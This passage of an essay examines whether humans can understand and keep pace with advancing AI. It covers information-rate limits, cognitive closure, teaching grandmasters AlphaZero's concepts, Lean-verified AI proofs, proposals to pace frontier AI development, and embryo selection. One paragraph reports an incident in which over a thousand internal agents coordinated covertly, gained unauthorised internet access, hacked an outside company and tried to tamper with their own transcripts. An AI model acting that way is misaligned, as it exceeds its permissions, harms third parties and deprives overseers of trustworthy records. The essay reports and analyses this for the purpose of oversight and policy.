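They work out how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Slow fingers don't fully explain the low rate, because people memorise information at similar rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One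 champion took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements (about 65 bits), a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes averaged 4.9 bits a second.

By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Almost none of that information affects what a person does. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at the human limit day and night for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They also predict that a brain implant wouldn't help a healthy person communicate much faster than they could by telephone.

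Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and understanding an AI's reasoning is a conscious task.

The figure also depends on what researchers count. Speech carries about 39 bits a second if they count sounds but about 13 if they count words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Zheng and Meister's table lists rates from about 5 to about 50 bits a second. Even the highest rate is tiny compared with what the senses take in, so the disagreement hardly affects their main point.

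A bigger problem for the no-catch-up argument is that bits per second measure the amount of information, not its difficulty. A 300-page mathematical proof might have 600,000 characters. At one bit per character and 10 bits a second, a person could read it in about 17 hours. Understanding it might take a specialist a year, and someone without the necessary background might never manage it. The limit that Zheng and Meister describe stops anyone from reading everything AI produces, but it doesn't show that any single idea is too hard for humans to understand.

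They also observe that people can consciously pursue only one line of thought at a time, a limit that may matter more for difficult ideas. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, and nobody knows why this limit exists. An idea that made sense only to someone who could follow a thousand lines of reasoning at once might therefore be a serious problem for human minds, even if it fit on one page.

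### Explanations that nobody could follow

Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and understandable. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. A full account would list all the facts and all the network's weights, which would be useless to the applicant. A short account of only income and debt would be easy to follow but would leave out the other 98 facts, which might have changed the decision.

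To show that the problem is unavoidable, he compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,022 shorter ones, so no method can give every string a shorter code of its own. Some decisions must therefore have no explanation that is both short and exact.

This is true, but it doesn't show that the important decisions are among them. Most possible files can't be compressed much, yet compression works well on ordinary documents because they are full of patterns. Similarly, a gas contains too many molecules for anyone to track, but temperature and pressure explain most of what engineers need to know about it. Such explanations leave things out, so they fail Yampolskiy's test of complete accuracy, as would almost every explanation people give one another.

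He also notes that some true mathematical statements can't be proved within a given formal system, and infers that some AI decisions have no explanation. But an AI that relied on the same system couldn't prove those statements either, so this limit doesn't create a gap between AI and humans. He suggests that people couldn't grasp a concept that required an IQ of 250, because nobody has scored that high. But on the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a bell curve that far, only about one person in 10²³ would reach it, so no test could show what such a score means.

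The practical argument is better. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Yampolskiy concedes that people with infinite time might belong to the same theoretical class as a superintelligence, but says that in practice they would fail to understand some of its explanations.

People work around their limited short-term memory by grouping items together. A mathematician who has proved a preliminary result can treat it as a single item in the next proof. This works only if an explanation breaks into parts that make sense separately. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that some strategies don't break into such parts, so people could check that such a strategy succeeds without ever understanding why.

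Its main example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake, and recognised it as decisive only after seeing how the game developed. Since they did come to appreciate it, the move is weak evidence for a permanent barrier. It is better evidence that people can be slow to see the value of a machine's idea, even in a game they have studied all their lives.

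### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that AI could have thoughts beyond human reach. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, able to run any program given enough time and memory. In his view, it differs from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

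Deutsch was responding partly to the astronomer Martin Rees, who has suggested that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If Rees means that our brains are too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If he means a barrier that no such help could remove, he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

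That last step isn't justified. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, yet it isn't supernatural, so one kind of mind could explain something that another can't. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can create explanations of any kind. But that is the claim in dispute, and the fact that brains are universal computers doesn't prove it.

Someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. A person could, in principle, work through a language model's calculations by hand. If the model needs a trillion operations for each token and the person does one operation a second, each token takes about 32,000 years. After a million years, the person would have about thirty tokens of text and might have no idea why the model produced them. Deutsch doesn't equate computing with understanding, so he needs the further assumption that a human mind can come to understand any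 correct explanation. The success of science supports this assumption, but only for the explanations people have found so far.

Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with serious brain defects. In his view, the others would have to learn the concepts of an unfamiliar culture, much as migrants learn a language, and many don't want to. He may be right about what they could do in principle. But if many people never learn those concepts, we can't infer much from universality about who will actually understand an AI's work.

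### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defends nearly the opposite view. He thinks humans may be unable to solve some old philosophical problems, including free will, personal identity and how the brain gives rise to conscious experience. In his view, these may be cases of cognitive closure, the inability of a kind of mind to grasp certain concepts. If so, extra time, memory or evidence wouldn't help, because the human mind can't form the concepts that a solution needs. Philosophers who hold such views about consciousness are known as mysterians.

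People failed for centuries to explain heredity and then succeeded, so a long history of failure doesn't show that a problem is permanently beyond human understanding. Biology doesn't show this either, although the brain evolved to help people survive and this surely affects how they do science. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, warns that writers often conclude from such constraints, without justification, that parts of reality are beyond human understanding.

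A limit on human understanding wouldn't automatically put AI ahead. If humans can't understand consciousness, AI might not be able to either. A permanent comprehension gap requires a concept that AI can grasp and humans can't. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on alien concepts in language models, distinguishes such concepts from ideas that humans are unlikely to think of but can understand once presented with them. Ideas of the second kind wouldn't create a permanent gap.

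It would be hard to tell the two apart in practice. Suppose an AI made excellent predictions with a concept that it failed to explain to anyone for fifty years. Humans might be closed to the concept, or they might need a better teacher or more time. No amount of failure would prove closure, though a long run of failures across many concepts would make it more believable. Deutsch's view is just as hard to refute. John Horgan's Scientific American essay *Is Science Infinite?* quotes him as saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". Someone who held this view could always reply that the answer was still to come, or that the mystery wasn't worth solving.

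### A truth that takes a million years to learn

Suppose that learning a certain truth takes a person a million years of constant study, even by the shortest possible route. Can humans understand it?

Deutsch would have to say that people can understand the truth, because the only obstacle is time. He admits that some problems would take a brain longer than the age of the universe, and treats this as a limit of speed. McGinn's view leads to the same answer. He considers a mind closed to a concept only if it would fail however long it tried, and a person with enough time would eventually succeed. The two opposing theories therefore both imply that people can understand the truth, even though nobody lives long enough to do so.

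Even an immortal student might run out of memory. At 10 bits a second, the student would take in about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 40 terabytes, in a million years. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could store at most 50 terabytes, which would be just enough, but they call this a vast overestimate. *Evolution of the human brain* gives a storage capacity of 1.25 terabytes, which would be full after about 32,000 years. The student could then succeed only by condensing each stage into a summary and forgetting the details, or by keeping notes. If understanding the truth required holding all the details in mind at once, lack of memory would have the same effect as cognitive closure.

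Dividing the work doesn't fully solve the problem. A million years is 25,000 careers of 40 years each, so if the material splits neatly, 25,000 specialists could each learn one part. Together they might apply the truth and check every step of the argument for it, but no one would see why the whole argument works. Passing the work down the generations has a similar drawback, because each new student has to learn what the earlier ones knew. Students normally avoid this by learning shortcuts, such as a calculus course that teaches in months what mathematicians took centuries to develop, but here even the shortest route takes a million years.

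A mind that thought like a human but a million times faster would learn in a year what would take a human a million years. Deutsch is right that this mind differs from ours only in degree, but an unaided human would die long before learning the same thing. Someone can therefore reject cognitive closure and still believe that AI will know things no unaided human will ever understand.

### Humans with their tools

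A natural reply is that AI should be compared with humans using their tools, not with unaided humans, because people have never done science with their brains alone. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* points out that people can't see X-rays or gravitational waves but have instruments that detect both. Writing, notation, computers and colleagues extend thinking in a similar way.

In *The end of science*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) use this idea against the mysterians. They argue that because people can combine mind-extending tools in endless new ways, anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it. This is a reasonable demand of someone who says "never", though probably an impossible one to meet. It has much less force against someone who says "not in time", because an endless supply of possible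 tools doesn't guarantee that the right one will arrive soon.

The reply also depends on whether people end up with the understanding themselves. Einstein said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's ideas observed that the pencil helped Einstein remember and correct his work, but the important results ended up in his head, where he could reason with them further. A program that checks proofs doesn't pass on understanding in this way.

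If the AI counts as one of the tools, the gap closes by definition, because humans plus AI understand whatever the AI understands, just as someone who owns a library has access to everything in it. Hutter makes a similar point about brains joined to computers. The combined mind might keep growing, but nearly all the growth would be in the artificial part, until the biological brain became superfluous. He sees this as humans gradually joining the machines rather than keeping up with them.

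People can test a tool by taking it away for a day and checking whether its user can still explain the idea, apply it to a new problem and notice when it goes wrong. A good diagram or course passes, because the user remembers what they learned from it. Such tools challenge the help premise, and an AI that teaches well might be the best of them.

### The most defensible version

The claim that humans can never understand what AI understands is the weakest version of the argument, because it depends on cognitive closure or something close to it. The claim that unmodified human brains will never match AI is much stronger. A brain of fixed size and speed has some limit, and nothing in physics suggests that AI's limit is as low. But this claim covers only people who never modify their brains, and some people probably will eventually.

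The most defensible version of the argument is about time. As long as AI improves faster than people can learn from it, nobody will understand its most advanced work soon enough to influence the decisions that depend on it. This could happen even if no concept is permanently beyond human understanding. Thirty years of rapid progress would be enough, even if AI then stopped improving and people eventually caught up. The argument would fail if AI progress stalled early, or if AI could teach people its discoveries about as quickly as it made them. Neither Deutsch's universality nor the 10-bit limit shows whether AI could teach that quickly, because that depends on how much good explanations can shorten learning.

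## Teaching, checking and slowing down: ways for humans to keep up with AI

If AI could teach people its discoveries about as fast as it made them, nobody would have to fall behind. People could also rely on work they don't fully understand if they could check it. Or they could slow AI down to give themselves more time. None of these approaches requires changing the human brain. So far, teaching has worked on a small scale, and checking works extremely well in mathematics but much less well elsewhere. The slowdowns AI companies have proposed would gain only a few months.

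### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers define, and searched for directions linked to AlphaZero's plans. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

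Nobody had words for these concepts, so the researchers taught them through puzzles, which were positions where the concept points to the best move. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's answers, along with part of its calculations, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
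|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 46% afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so in one line of play White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

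These numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, and the later puzzles may have been easier. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the right move in a later puzzle. But the scores may understate how much the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

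The study shows that people can learn some of a machine's knowledge, but gives little indication of how much. It also shows how slow teaching can be. AlphaZero dates from 2017, and six years later researchers had taught a few of its concepts to four people. The researchers were also studying a finished program, whereas an AI that kept improving would add new concepts while they worked.

### What Go players learned by themselves

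Professional Go players have learned from AI on a much larger scale and less formally. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs came out the following year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how human play changed, using 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They included only the first 60 moves of each game.

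For every move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the best move it could find. If the best move gave a 52% chance and the player's gave 49%, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97.

Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Before 2016, the move in each game that first departed from every earlier game on record scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, so the difference almost disappeared. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

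Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains of 0.6 percentage points per move simply added up, they would be worth about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, even though nearly every game has reached a position with no recorded precedent by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the best line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

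The study compares play before and after 2016 but has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so it can't prove that AI caused the change. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether trying new moves made players better. But a sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain without AI, and it happened without anyone putting the programs' knowledge into words.

Both studies are evidence against the premise that AI can't raise human understanding much. Teaching narrows the comprehension gap and slightly narrows the quality gap, which remains large in chess. It doesn't narrow the speed and number gaps.

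### How Lean gives certainty without understanding

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a precise formal language. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A small core program then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, regardless of who wrote it.

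Readers then have to trust only the core program, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. People can still get the statement wrong. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgot to write that the two numbers must be prime, Lean would accept a proof of something trivial. People therefore have to read the theorem and its definitions carefully, but they can skip the proof.

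The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof that took about six weeks of work with Claude. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Members of the Lean community independently compiled the code, and every line passed. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together in about 2050.

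Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but when DeepTech's article appeared they had not yet worked out why. Reading the code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. A good explanation might be far shorter, but somebody has to find it.

Formal checking handles the number gap well, because computers can check proofs in volumes that no group of people could read. It also removes the need to trust the AI. But it doesn't narrow the comprehension gap. People can use a theorem they don't understand, but they can't easily adapt its proof to a new problem or see which of its assumptions matter.

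### How quickly experts digested the autumn proofs

Three results in theoretical computer science show that people can sometimes absorb an AI's proof very quickly.

On 26 October, OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve 3-SAT. The refutation came with a Lean proof, so its correctness was not in doubt. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

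Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other standard assumptions. One was that the time needed to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero must grow essentially as n². The new method lowers the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overhead. The method therefore has little practical use, and most of its value lies in what people can learn from it.

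In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who made the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

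Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than reading it, because it is hard to remove the unnecessary parts without knowing which parts the proof needs. This assumes that people simplified the proof themselves rather than having another AI do it.

We would also expect people to do best in these cases, because famous problems attract the best specialists, who set aside other work to study a solution. But OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October alone. If five experts needed two weeks to digest each of 300 results, the batch would take 3,000 person-weeks, or about 60 years of work for one person. The world has enough mathematicians to do that once, but probably not every month, especially since only a few people know each subfield well enough.

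Some results may never be properly written up. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an online essay, complains that people post important counterexamples on social media with no intention of writing them up, leaving other mathematicians to do it. AI might do some of this work too. *Math after AI* (2026) argues that anyone who hopes AI can't write exposition or build theories will be disappointed. Good machine-written explanations would make results much faster to understand, but people would still have to read them.

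One way to avoid a backlog is to produce less. The MIT mathematician Etingof (2026) advises students to "keep abreast of the math in anything you discuss with AI". Students who follow this advice can use AI only as fast as they can learn from it. That protects their understanding, but it may put them at a disadvantage against rivals who publish faster.

### What happens if young researchers leave

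Digesting new results requires experts, and training an expert takes about ten years. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

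DeepTech also reports that more than three-quarters of the survey's respondents said the speed of AI was sapping their motivation to do research. Over half of those who used AI in their work disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17% paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Someone who is now less likely to stay in the field may still be very likely to stay, and people often say they might leave a career without doing so. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) treats the result as a sure sign that the field is dying, which is more than it can show. The survey does show that many of the people who would have to understand AI's mathematics in the 2030s already have doubts about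 staying.

How much this matters depends partly on what mathematics is for. If the aim is to produce true theorems, a society could give its resources to whoever or whatever produces the most. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, rejects this view and regards mathematics as a human practice that can't survive unless people have the chance to study and think about it. But even someone who cares only about theorems has a reason to keep human experts, because somebody has to confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means and decide which problems are worth solving.

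The same could happen in AI research, where the consequences could be worse. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems in AI systems. A company could lose these skills within a few years and not notice until something went wrong.

### Why other fields are harder to check

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the right answer is much easier to establish there than at the frontier of science or medicine. A drug's safety depends on how real bodies react to it, so no proof can replace a trial. On policy questions, people may not even agree on what counts as success.

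Formal methods can still help with parts of such problems. For example, an engineer can prove that a program never divides by zero. But nobody knows how to write "this AI will do what its developers intend" as a statement that Lean could check. Developers therefore have to rely on tests and records of what their systems do.

A capable AI can interfere with those records. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete separate cybersecurity tests but coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised access to the internet, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An AI can't get Lean to accept a false step, but it might mislead a person who has only its transcript. Companies could use other AI systems to check the records, but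 Chan and colleagues say nobody has yet made this reliable.

### Asking for the option to slow down

The incident alarmed even people who had favoured rapid progress. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

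A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories wrote that automated research could improve AI faster than people can understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

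The letter is a request for the ability to slow AI development, not for a slowdown. OpenAI as a company endorsed it in similar terms, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company believes that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to control its pace.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve AI (Amodei, 2026). The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies (Amodei, 2026). Amodei opposes a complete pause but wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and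 a government agency could extend the wait.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

The proposal would directly lengthen the time between one generation of self-improving AI and the next. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model. Suppose that AI's capability doubles every six months and research speeds up in proportion. A two-month-old model is then still 79% as capable as the newest, so the wait slows research only slightly. If capability doubles every month, the older model is only 25% as capable. The same wait therefore slows research more as progress speeds up.

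The forecasting group AI Futures Project has a model of how AI progress might accelerate, and two analyses use it to estimate the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) looks at when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks at when superintelligence will arrive.

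| Wait after each new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The rule applies to every new generation of models, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and his figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Both analyses use the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

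Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer "very nearly makes me speechless". Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had spoken in September of gaining an extra year or two, which neither version would achieve.

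Slowing AI down would make all four parts of the intelligence gap grow more slowly and give people more time for teaching and checking. It wouldn't close any part of the gap. Existing systems would still think just as fast and run in just as many copies. Four months would have been plenty for the simpler proofs of October, but it is very little compared with the six years between AlphaZero and the first lessons for grandmasters.

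Chan and colleagues suggest stronger measures. Governments could limit how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period, or allow companies to continue only if they monitor their automated research properly. They could also supervise the data centres that run this research and prepare ways to pause particular jobs there. Chan and colleagues also propose helping governments respond faster, for instance with emergency plans written in advance.

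### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI development could lead to more deaths from disease by delaying cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it cured a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, a four-month delay would mean 200,000 more deaths. Amodei takes this harm seriously, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. The harm is easier to accept for a delay of a few months than for one of many years, and it has to be weighed against the chance that faster progress ends in disaster.

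Critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry's established firms shape the rules to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The objection has some basis, since audits and risk assessments burden small companies more than large ones. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly restrict whichever companies had the most capable models. Chan and colleagues worry about a related abuse, in which a government slows down every company except one it favours.

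The hardest objection to slowing down is that rivals might not. Axios describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1 instead of 3. The same logic applies to countries. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

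Enforcement could change the companies' choice. If an inspector always caught a company that raced and imposed a penalty of 2, racing would bring 2 instead of 3 against a company that slowed down, and −1 instead of 0 against one that raced. Slowing down would then be the better choice in both cases.

But an inspector would have to know what a company was doing with an unreleased model. The company could also divide one large improvement into many small ones, each too small to require a wait. Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. Whichever rule governments chose, they would need a way to verify that rivals were obeying it, and the signatories of the July letter say the tools for this do not yet exist.

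## Raising human intelligence by biological means

Besides learning from AI, checking its work and slowing it down, people could try to improve the human brain itself. Vinge called raising human intelligence "intelligence amplification", and he included any improvement in how people find or share information. In 1993, he thought someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers.

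Biological intelligence amplification changes or extends the brain itself. Some methods are old and cheap. In *SRG 4*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant estimated that treating iodine deficiency adds 3 to 4 IQ points on average. Another guessed that falling lead levels had added about 5 points between the late 1970s and early 1990s. But these measures only remove harm, and taking people beyond the existing human range would require newer methods.

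### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes a biological version of Good's feedback loop, in which enhanced people rewrite their own genomes and become better at planning the next rewrite. Pearce, a philosopher, doesn't expect this to come from parents choosing their children's genes, because he thinks those gains would build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he calls "not a BioSingularity".

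The loop is faster in adults because nobody has to wait for a child to grow up. A person uses AI software to simulate a genetic change, makes the change in their own cells, and then plans the next one with a better mind and better software.

One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine", and it still seemed to work. Others pointed out that this version has the same weaknesses as the original and a new one, since even a person far more intelligent than von Neumann would not have the time or memory to become an expert in every field.

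Pearce's example shows how complicated the edits could get. Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor called NR2B. The mice learned better but also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the change and then edits a second gene to dull the pain. That gene has other effects, so each correction may need another.

The loop also lacks a way to deliver the genes. Pearce expected that equipment would soon be able to load genes into up to 100,000 cells at a time. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, so treating them all would take about a million loads, even if surgeons could reach them. Many of the relevant genes probably also have much of their effect while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult might achieve little.

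Testing is just as hard. Pearce admits that proper trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them. He expects "biohackers" to experiment on themselves instead. But a self-improvement loop depends on knowing whether the last change worked, and a few self-experimenters could rarely distinguish a real gain from the effects of practice, luck or wishful thinking.

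### How embryo selection works

Choosing among embryos is much less ambitious, and companies already sell it. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a small sample of its cells and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers find those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Parents who want a child with a high IQ can choose the embryo with the highest score.

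The average gain is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos from the same parents, multiplied by how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo is likely to be. This multiplier is 0.56 for the best of two embryos, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred adds less than going from one to ten.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that embryo selection would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They simulated ten million couples, assuming that predicted IQ varied among each couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that the best of ten embryos had a predicted IQ 11.5 points, or 1.54 standard deviations, above that of a randomly chosen one. No genetic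 score could yet predict IQ nearly that well, so the calculation applied to a future technology.

### Correcting the 11.5 points

To update the figure, we need to know how well current scores distinguish between siblings, which they often do less well than they distinguish between strangers. Among strangers, a variant may be linked to high IQ partly because the families that carry it are richer or better educated. Siblings share a home, so that part of the link doesn't help tell them apart.

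A recent commercial score correlates at 0.41 with a short reasoning test among unrelated people in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Siblings who differ by one standard deviation in the score differ on average by 0.36 standard deviations on the test. The test has only 13 questions, so its results are noisy. Correcting for the noise and adding data from American children raises the sibling figure to about 0.45.

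IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and the genetic variance among siblings is only half that in the population. The spread among siblings is therefore about 15 × √½ × 0.45, or 4.8 points, instead of 7.5.

| Embryos to choose from | Average gain with Shulman and Bostrom's spread (7.5) | Average gain with the recent score (4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
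| 20 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 12.0 |

Without the correction for noise, the gain from ten embryos would be about 6 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic of the technology, also gives 6 points, but as the maximum for any score of this kind. The essay adds that ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because test noise averages out over many children while a real gain does not. But the noise does mean that parents could never tell whether selection had worked for their own child.

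In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain at most 9 IQ points. The newer estimate of 7.4 points is below that limit but uncertain. Outsiders can't fully check the score behind it because the developers keep the formula secret. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* studied other scores and found that about half of their predictive power came from differences between families. If the commercial score's correlation of 0.41 also fell by half among siblings, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain only about 3 points.

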